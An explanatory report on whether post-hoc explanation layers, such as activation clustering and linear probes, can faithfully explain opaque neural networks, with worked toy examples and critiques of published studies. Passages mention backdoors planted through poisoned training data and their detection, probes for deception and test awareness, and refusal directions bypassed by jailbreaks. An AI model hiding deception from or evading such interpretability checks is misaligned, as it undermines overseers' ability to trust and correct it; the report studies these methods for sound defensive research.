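# Can an opaque model be made interpretable after training by adding an explanation layer?

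## The claim and what a faithful explanation would have to do

Interpretability research studies what trained AI models have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Most of these models are neural networks. Developers train them for performance, using a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well, and no one writes down the method the finished network should use to produce those outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The resulting model is opaque, meaning that its owner can inspect every input, output and internal number and still be unable to tell from them why it produced a given output.

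An explanation layer is a tool that restates a model's internal numbers in terms a person can understand. It is post-hoc, meaning that it is added after training and leaves the model unchanged. The hope that this can work is at least a decade old. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is any other information people can get from it. One advantage of post-hoc explanation, according to Lipton, is that people can interpret opaque models "after-the-fact, without sacrificing predictive performance".

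Lipton also retells a case that shows why anyone would want this. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died, so the model's accuracy on past patients did not reveal the problem. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

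### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear rule (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network's internal layers compute while processing a particular input, so they change from input to input.

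One example is a toy network that rates film reviews from two inputs, the number of words of praise (*p*) and the number of words of complaint (*n*). Its internal layer has two activations, the difference *d* = *p* − *n* and the total *t* = *p* + *n*. Its output is 2*d* + 0*t*, and a positive output means a favourable review. A review with three words of praise and one of complaint gives *d* = 2, *t* = 4 and an output of 4.

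This model has only six weights, so a person can understand it by reading them. It meets Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, which requires that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. A network with billions of weights fails that test on size alone, and Lipton points out that a large enough linear model or decision tree would too. Full access to the network's weights does not help much, because there are still too many calculations for a person to step through.

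A trained network is hard to explain partly because of its size, and also because its activations have no names. The toy network's activations have names because a person designed it. Researchers first hoped to label activations one at a time, but found that a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Barez and colleagues add that some of what a network represents may have no ready human description. An explanation layer therefore has to find the right units as well as name them.

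### Four claims of rising strength

The claim that an opaque model can be made interpretable after training can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people defending a weak version of the claim against critics of a strong version.

1. *Attachable.* Someone can fit an explanation layer to the model, and the layer will return readable output.
2. *Decodable.* The layer shows what information a person can read out of the activations, whether or not the model uses it.
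3. *Used.* The layer shows what the model relies on to produce its output, so that changing those things changes the output as the explanation predicts.
4. *Complete.* The account covers enough of the computation for someone to rely on it, for instance to conclude that the model has no hidden aim, or to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

These are the measure for every method discussed below, from clusters of activations to translators into sentences.

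The toy network already shows that a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. Anyone can always recover the exact total number of opinionated words from *t*, but the weight from *t* to the output is zero, so the network doesn't use that total.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make similar distinctions using the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. If altering those activations changes the model's rate of refusal, the researcher can also say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions.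 That result still doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's training).

These slips are common in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite classifiers that read a property out of a model's activations with high accuracy, although pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite a case where removing some components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the finding did not hold reliably on other data.

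Showing that an explanation is complete is even harder than showing that the model uses what it describes. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. For many purposes this matters little, but it matters a good deal when the aim is to show that something is absent. Safety researchers most want to examine a model's internals for this purpose, because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

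### Changing activations to see what follows

Researchers test whether a model uses something by intervening, which means deliberately changing the model's activations to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Steering adds a chosen amount along some direction in the activations to push the output one way. In the table below, review A has three words of praise and one of complaint. Review B has no words of praise and one of complaint, so B on its own gives *d* = −1, *t* = 1 and an output of −2.

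| What happens during the run on review A | *d* | *t* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate *d* (set it to zero) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablate *t* (set it to zero) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch *d* from review B | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Patch *t* from review B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Steer by adding 3 to *d* | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The output changes whenever *d* changes and is unaffected by *t*. But the size of an effect depends on the replacement value. If the ablation had set *d* to 0.5, its average over the two reviews, the output would have been 1 instead of 0.

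The same operations can be performed on thousands of numbers at once in large models, but the results are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a direction in the activations of language models that steers them towards or away from refusing. This is good evidence that the models use this direction, but as Barez and colleagues say, it does not show that the direction is the only way the models represent refusal, or that it captures all of it.

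### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from research on language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, perhaps worse than no explanation. Lipton gave much the same warning in 2016 and cited a human precedent in admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination.

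Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also use an artificial example to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

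A more natural test is fidelity, the rate at which an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. High fidelity is useful but not enough. Suppose every review in a collection contains exactly one word of complaint, as A and B do. Then *t* always equals *d* + 2, and the formula 2*t* − 4 gives the toy network's output as exactly as 2*d* does. The explanation that the network counts opinionated words, doubles the count and subtracts four would have perfect fidelity on this collection, but it would be wrong. Ablating *t* exposes the error. On review A, the explanation predicts that the output will fall to −4, but the network still returns 4.

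A more varied set of reviews would also have caught the mistake in that example, but some mistakes can't be caught with any set of inputs. For example, a network that doubles *p* and *n* before subtracting gives the same output as the toy network on every possible review, yet an account of the steps in one is false of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state the assumption to open it to debate, and it is hard to defend as a general truth about networks. From here on, a faithful explanation therefore has to predict what happens when someone changes the computation as well as when they leave it alone. Even this requirement does not always single out one explanation, for reasons that later theorems make precise.

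Jacovi and Goldberg argue against a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This seems right. No explanation short of the network itself is complete without qualification, so the claim of completeness only makes sense relative to a purpose, and anyone who makes it ought to state that purpose.

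### Random baselines

An explanation method can also fail more crudely, by producing the same sort of output whatever the model has learned. Researchers check for this with a random baseline. They run the method on an untrained model, or replace the method's own learned parts with random ones, and see how well it still scores.

The historical case concerns saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the classifier's score. Many refinements followed, and researchers often chose among them by how sensible the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on how the maps look.

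In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing learned remained. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal as this happens. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, showed no change however many layers were randomised, on every architecture and dataset in the study. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. A network can only reach that accuracy by memorising, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

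Some methods gave a mixed result that is perhaps more instructive. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the experimenters randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in its maps, even though their signed values had lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which carries the input's shape into the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and found that the pictures were strikingly similar.

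The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the day, they found that parts of its brain predicted the emotions on display. The paper collects reports of similar false discoveries across interpretability methods and adds its own experiments. One experiment tested probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations, in this case whether a film review was favourable. They did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But when the experimenters reset the model's weights at random a hundred times and trained new probes on each copy, the results for the trained model were not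 statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer.

The toy network suggests why. If its first four weights were random, its two activations would be random mixtures of *p* and *n*. Two such mixtures almost always keep enough information from the input to determine both numbers, so a probe could still recover *p* − *n* without error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained model. With a hundred copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. If the test fails, the score gives no sign that training put the information in the model, though the model may still contain it. Passing shows that the explanation depends on something the model learned, but not that the explanation is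 faithful. A surprising amount of published work has not tried even this minimal test.

### Who expects what

Researchers who accept all of the above still disagree about how far explanation layers can go.

Some researchers expect to reverse-engineer finished models. Barez and colleagues call this ambitious interpretability and treat a 2025 essay by Leo Gao as its statement. Gao argues that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failure modes or deception, so researchers must aim for a full account of a model's internal algorithms, which in this report's terms means completeness. They work toward it by meeting looser tests first and tightening them over time. Gao says that current tools fall far short of this goal.

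Pragmatists, for whom Barez and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and co-authors (2025), doubt that safety work needs so much. They pick concrete tasks, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, and use whatever works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. For some of these tasks a decodable signal is enough. If a probe reliably flags dangerous requests, its operator may not care whether the model uses the same signal. But a merely correlated signal may become unreliable when conditions change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatists but adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no random baseline.

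Others think that a model has to be made interpretable during training. Cynthia Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models is the best-known version of this view, and the company Guide Labs now builds language models along these lines. The abstract of a 2023 NeurIPS workshop talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, summarizes the reasoning. It counts an explanation as faithful if the importance assigned to a feature matches how much ablating that feature changes the output, and it claims that post-hoc explanations of large networks trained in the usual way are consistently unfaithful by this standard. The abstract offers no figures and predates much of the work on sparse autoencoders and replacement models, so it is better evidence that people hold this view than that it is correct. Building structure into a model also does not by itself guarantee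 faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a mechanism inside language models whose weights indicate which words the model draws on. Some researchers had regarded attention as interpretable by design, until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights faithfully explained the output.

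## Grouping a model's activations into clusters

One of the simplest explanation layers sorts a model's activations into groups. A researcher runs many inputs through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and uses a clustering algorithm to group inputs with similar activations. The researcher then looks at the inputs in each group and tries to identify what they have in common.

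The usual algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the activations. It assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means does not use the model's output, and it tends to separate inputs along whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses that variation.

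The toy network from the previous section shows that k-means can group activations by a quantity the network ignores. Suppose the network rates four reviews whose counts of praise and complaint words are (2, 1), (1, 2), (12, 11) and (11, 12). The first and third are favourable and have *d* = 1, and the other two have *d* = −1. The total *t* is 3 for the short reviews and 23 for the long ones. With *k* = 2, k-means puts the short reviews in one cluster and the long reviews in the other, so it groups them by *t* rather than *d*. With *k* = 4, every review gets its own cluster and the cluster predicts the verdict perfectly, but the clusters still divide the favourable reviews by length, which did not affect the verdict.

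### Earlier uses

Activation clustering was used early on in security. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding poisoned training examples, which carry a small trigger and a wrong label. The trained network then gives that label to any input with the trigger. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the network to assign this label to poisoned and clean examples for different reasons, and the difference to be visible in its last hidden layer. For each label, they reduced the activations to fewer dimensions and split them into two clusters.

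K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a further measure, such as the silhouette score, which is high when the two clusters are well separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports these scores for triggers that work on normally trained networks. The scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that included triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored higher. These triggers are a harder case than the one Chen and colleagues had in mind, but the 2021 overview reports that clustering can also fail on deliberately poisoned data when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

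*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that uses clusters as concepts. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of road. It resizes each segment, runs it through the network, and clusters the segments by their activations at one layer. It then discards outliers and scores each cluster's importance to the class. People don't have to collect examples of each concept by hand, but they still have to choose the settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 50 images per class, three segment sizes, one particular layer and 10 clusters, and lets the user change all of these.

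In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) clustered the activations in several layers. They counted how many inputs moved from each cluster in one layer to each cluster in the next, and called the common sequences decision paths. In a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and the average images suggested four styles of writing a zero. All four paths passed through the same cluster in a later layer, so the clusters there did not distinguish the styles.

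### How Cluster Paths works

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) developed this idea in *Cluster Paths*, adding measurements and larger models. Their method leaves the network's weights unchanged and has four steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the activations at chosen layers.
2. Apply k-means to each layer separately and store the centres.
3. Run a new input through the network and find the nearest centre at each of those layers.
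4. Write down the numbers of those clusters in order. This sequence is the input's cluster path.

An input that falls in cluster 0 at the first chosen layer, cluster 2 at the second and cluster 1 at the third has the path 0→2→1. Kroeger and Bindschaedler hypothesize that inputs with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts and that the network will treat them similarly. They define four metrics.

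- *Path complexity* is the number of possible paths, found by multiplying the numbers of clusters. Three layers with three clusters each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- *Weighted-path purity* measures how far paths separate the true classes. The purity of a path is the share of its inputs that belong to its commonest class, and the overall score averages these shares, with larger paths counting for more.
- *Path agreement* is the share of layers at which an input keeps its cluster after someone alters it slightly. If a little noise turns 0→2→1 into 0→2→0, agreement is two thirds.
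- *Decision-alignment faithfulness* is the rate at which a second model can predict the network's output from the path alone.

They compute the last of these by first turning each path into a string of bits. With three clusters per layer, clusters 0, 1 and 2 become 100, 010 and 001, so the path 0→2→1 becomes 100 001 010. They then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's answer from these strings. Despite its name, this score measures fidelity, not faithfulness as the previous section uses the word.

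### A planted shortcut

Kroeger and Bindschaedler first experimented on a network with a known flaw. With 90% probability, they pasted a red square on each small photograph of a cat and a blue square on each one of a dog. A network trained on these pictures reached 96.5% accuracy on test images made the same way. When they randomised the colours of the squares, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

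They then clustered activations at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three layers and three clusters at the last. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths through these clusters.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

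The split by colour is almost perfect. Anyone who looked through the images on the first two paths would notice the squares and have good reason to suspect a shortcut. Saliency maps and a search for each image's nearest neighbours in activation space gave similar evidence.

The clusters show that colour is decodable at these layers and dominates the differences between images. However, the evidence that the network *relies* on colour is the fall in accuracy when the experimenters changed the images' colours, a test that needs no clusters. Weighted purity also fell, from 0.96 to 0.54, when the colours were random, but this adds little. The fourth clustered layer consists of the network's own output scores, so images on the same path tend to get the same answer, and purity is close to accuracy.

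The paths also show how easy it is to misname a cluster. The mixed-colour path is identical to the red path until the last step, so at the three earlier layers the two clusters separate blue squares from everything else. Someone who looked at the most common members of the non-blue cluster would probably call it "red patch", but "not blue" would be more accurate. Using three clusters at those layers might have separated red from the rest, or divided the images in some other way.

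### What the faithfulness score measures

The main faithfulness results come from a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair, with 87% accuracy on test images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped the activations in each of four layers into five clusters. Only 131 of the 625 possible paths through these clusters occurred in 10,000 training images, and the 40 most common paths accounted for 93% of the images.

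| What the random forest sees | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the final layer | about 90% |

They interpret the rise from 71% to 81% as evidence that the intermediate layers add information about the network's decisions. Those layers do improve the forest's predictions, but the final layer would predict the network's answer perfectly without clustering. It again consists of the network's output scores, one for each hair type, and the answer is the type with the highest score. The 71% therefore reflects the information lost when k-means reduces the five scores to one of five groups, and the other layers recover part of it. Using more clusters in the final layer also improves the predictions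 because less information is lost. Both improvements could occur even if the clusters didn't correspond to steps in the network's reasoning.

The 78% from the earlier layers is more informative, since it does not draw on the output scores. But Kroeger and Bindschaedler report no random baseline for this score, so we can't tell how much of it reflects anything the network learned. One baseline would be to cluster the activations of an untrained copy of the network and train a forest to predict the trained network's answers from those clusters. Hair colour depends largely on pixel colours, which random layers tend to preserve, so this baseline might score quite well, as the probes on random copies of BERT did.

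The study does not include a stronger test, which would move an image's activations from one cluster to another and check whether the output changes as the path predicts. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge this limit, writing that cluster paths provide "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees". They offer the method as a complement to circuit analysis, which tries to trace the computation itself.

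Some of their interpretations go further than that. Two paths for grey hair, 2→1→2→4 and 1→1→2→4, differ only at the first clustered layer. The first contains men and women in photographs with coloured tints, and the second contains men in formal suits. They conclude from a misclassified man who fits the second pattern that clothing and hair shade "very likely guided the network's decision". But both paths merge at the next layer and lead to the same answer. The suits may matter to the network, or they may be like length in the toy example, which shows up in the activations but has no effect on the output. Editing the suits out of the photographs would help show whether they affect the answer.

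Their robustness results raise a similar doubt. When they rotated, shifted and rescaled the photographs slightly, path agreement fell to 77% at the strongest setting, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. They read the drop as an early warning that the network's internal representation is drifting. It could equally mean that many changes of cluster don't affect the answer, for instance when an input lies near the border between two clusters. If so, a path is a less direct record of the decision than their hypothesis requires.

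Clusters can still have practical uses, such as flagging inputs unlike the training data, which requires only that rare paths reliably correlate with unfamiliar inputs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used rare paths this way, and reported scores of about 0.97 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Their detector beat all three rival methods on all three training datasets, though only narrowly on one. It clusters six summary statistics of each layer instead of the activations themselves. They also tuned it on random internet images from a collection that supplied one of the seven test sets, which may have helped it a little.

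### Larger models, and the choice of layers and *k*

A vision transformer has more layers to choose from than a small network. In one trained on images from 1,000 classes, Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered three of the twelve internal blocks and the output scores. With 20 clusters in each block and 100 at the output, there were 800,000 possible paths, of which 28,712 occurred. They take this 3.6% as a sign that the model concentrates on a few routes. But they used only 150,000 images, so at most 19% of the paths could have occurred. The paths that did occur averaged about five images each, and the 1,000 most common covered just under half of the images.

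Because there were so many paths, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, name the clusters. It compared grids of images from paths that differed at a single layer and returned labels such as "Cool blue hues" and "Warm red-orange tones". Many of the labels look sensible, but the researchers prompted it to name the motif that best distinguished each group, without the option to answer that there was none. Grids of randomly chosen images would have been a useful control, since a capable language model can probably find a theme in those too.

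There is no agreed way to choose *k*. İrsoy and Alpaydın prefer too many clusters to too few. Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the smallest number at which their faithfulness score levels off. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), which applies k-means to the activations of single units, uses five because more clusters mostly repeated the same labels. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) looks for clusters of false answers in a language model and picks the *k* that brings the share of false answers in each cluster closest to 0% or 100%. This approach is riskier because giving every point its own cluster would make the score perfect. The researchers also say that the clustering itself showed no obvious pattern.

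K-means also forces every point into a cluster. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered 25,000 sentences of reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using activations from layer 15. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave points out, classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The researchers used k-means with 12 clusters for their main analysis, partly because it covered every sentence. The agreement between these clusters and independent labels for what each sentence was doing in the argument was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The clusters may still reflect something real about the model, but it is mostly not what those labels describe.

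The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions in a text and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. In each of three language models, the activations for the ten positions largely overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters at the next, which was layer 17 in one model, 24 in another and 29 in the third. Someone who looked only at the earlier layer might have wrongly concluded that the model kept no record of the position, when that information may have been in other parts of the text or in directions that the plots left out.

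*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that inputs with related meanings converge in the middle and late layers of three language models, and that shuffling the labels as a control removes the effect. This makes it unlikely that the grouping is an accident of the measure. It is still unknown whether the models use the grouping, and the study leaves testing this with activation patching to later work.

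### Intervening on clusters

Some recent studies do intervene. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, compared three ways of grouping the last-layer activations of language models: k-means, a slower hierarchical method, and their own method, which learns a codebook of 400 typical activations. To test a cluster, they removed its direction from the activation behind the model's answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. If *h* is the activation and *v* is the cluster's average, the altered activation is

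*h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*.

This test improves on predicting the output from cluster numbers. In the toy example with two clusters, the short reviews average *d* = 0 and *t* = 3. Removing the direction of that average sets *t* to zero and does not change the output, so the test correctly shows that the network does not use the grouping by length.

The size of an effect is harder to interpret. On a news-sorting task, removing the cluster's direction changed the confidence of RoBERTa, an early language model, by 0.726 for the codebook, 0.718 for k-means and 0.722 for the hierarchical method. The same test on the larger Llama 2 gave only 0.028, 0.010 and 0.026. An activation usually lies near the average of its own cluster, so removing that direction can remove most of the activation. Review A has *d* = 2 and *t* = 4. If its cluster had the same average, removing the direction would set both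 numbers to zero and the output would fall from 4 to 0, which would not show that only *d* mattered. Yu and colleagues compare their method with other clusterings and with sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a sum of several directions instead of assigning it to one group. Removing the average of all activations, or of an unrelated cluster, and comparing the results would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

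In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) refined k-means clusters into regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which its activations vary. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, two open-weight language models. Some regions are broad and cover a topic such as films, while others are narrow and cover a single word in different contexts. Adding regions produced more narrow ones in both models, but Gemma's became mostly narrow while Llama's stayed mostly broad. The kind of concept that clustering finds therefore depends on both the model and the number of regions.

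They also steered the models by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. In most settings this worked better than steering with features from sparse autoencoders, typically scoring about twice as high for coherent text on the intended theme. This is the best evidence here that clusters can identify places in activation space that affect what a model does, but it doesn't show whether an unsteered model's computation depends on which region an activation falls in.

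Researchers also cannot tell from a clear cluster where to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used lenses, which translate activations into the words a model is leaning towards, and found that intervention does not necessarily work best on the components where a behaviour is most visible. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) starts from the observation that a language model can produce continuations with much the same meaning through different patterns of internal activity, and groups the continuations jointly by meaning and internal pattern. A method that scores its clusters only on how well they predict the output cannot tell such cases apart.

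## Probes that read information out of activations

With a probe, the researcher chooses a property in advance, whereas clustering leaves the researcher to work out what the inputs in each group have in common. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the model's activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, and researchers found many such properties. Researchers now use probes on large language models to look for truthfulness, deception and awareness of being tested.

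### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the standard version. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the finished model and records the activations *h* at one layer. The probe turns them into a probability for each possible label:

*f*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

*W* holds a row of weights for each label and *b* holds an offset for each, so *Wh* + *b* gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, to raise the probability of the correct labels. Because the probe is linear, training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not used in training.

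With two labels, the probe reduces to one direction *w* in activation space and a threshold. It labels an activation *h* as having the property when *w*·*h* is above the threshold. Some recent studies compute *w* without training, as the average activation for examples with the property minus the average for examples without it.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. They used probes on image classifiers to predict the class of each image. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once along the way, by one percentage point.

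Later layers do not contain more information about the class, because no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file as raw numbers. The printout contains more information, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion in time to run. Likewise, a linear probe's accuracy at each layer is evidence of how easily a property can be read from that layer's activations. Researchers have often gone further and treated the layer with the best accuracy as the one where the network computes the property.

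Even the modest reading of a probe's result needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that in a small handwritten-digit network with random, untrained weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers.

### Information that the network ignores

The film-review network carried a total that it did not use. A smaller network shows how a probe behaves in such a case. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = 3*x*₂. The output is 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂.

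A probe that outputs 1 whenever *h*₂ is above 1.5 predicts *x*₂ correctly on every input. But ablating *h*₂ never changes the network's output, so the network doesn't use the information that the probe reads.

Correlated inputs cause a subtler error. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in the researcher's data, and each value appears in half of the examples. The researcher trains a probe for *x*₁, which the network does use. The activations (*h*₁, *h*₂) are (0, 0) when *x*₁ is 0 and (1, 3) when it is 1. The difference between the two groups' average activations is the direction (1, 3), and ordinary training that starts from zero weights finds the same direction. The probe therefore computes *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ and outputs 1 when the result is above 5, the midpoint between the two groups.

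| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | In the probe's training data? | *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ | Probe's answer for *x*₁ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is perfect on data like its training data but wrong on every input where *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, because it mostly reads *x*₂. Steering along the probe's direction would still change the output, since that direction has a small component along *h*₁, but the effect would be less than a third of that of an equally long step along *h*₁.

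Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a researcher cannot test whether the model represents them separately.

### Properties that the task does not need

Trained networks also carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks decide. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to detect tense in both groups of networks.

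The probes did about equally well on both networks. In one design, they reached 82.9% accuracy on the network trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% on the network trained only on the past tense, where guessing would give 50%. The two networks' scores were also close when the probes predicted whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%), and likewise for the object (76.1% and 75.5%). The probes could not have succeeded by memorising verbs or nouns, because the relevant words in the training set did not appear in the test set.

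Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that another system had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues used the same design but started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell, but it was still almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, though it had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information but did the task equally well. This suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity, and large language models have far more capacity than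 the networks in this study.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also score well because it, rather than the model, has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this using part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

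| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

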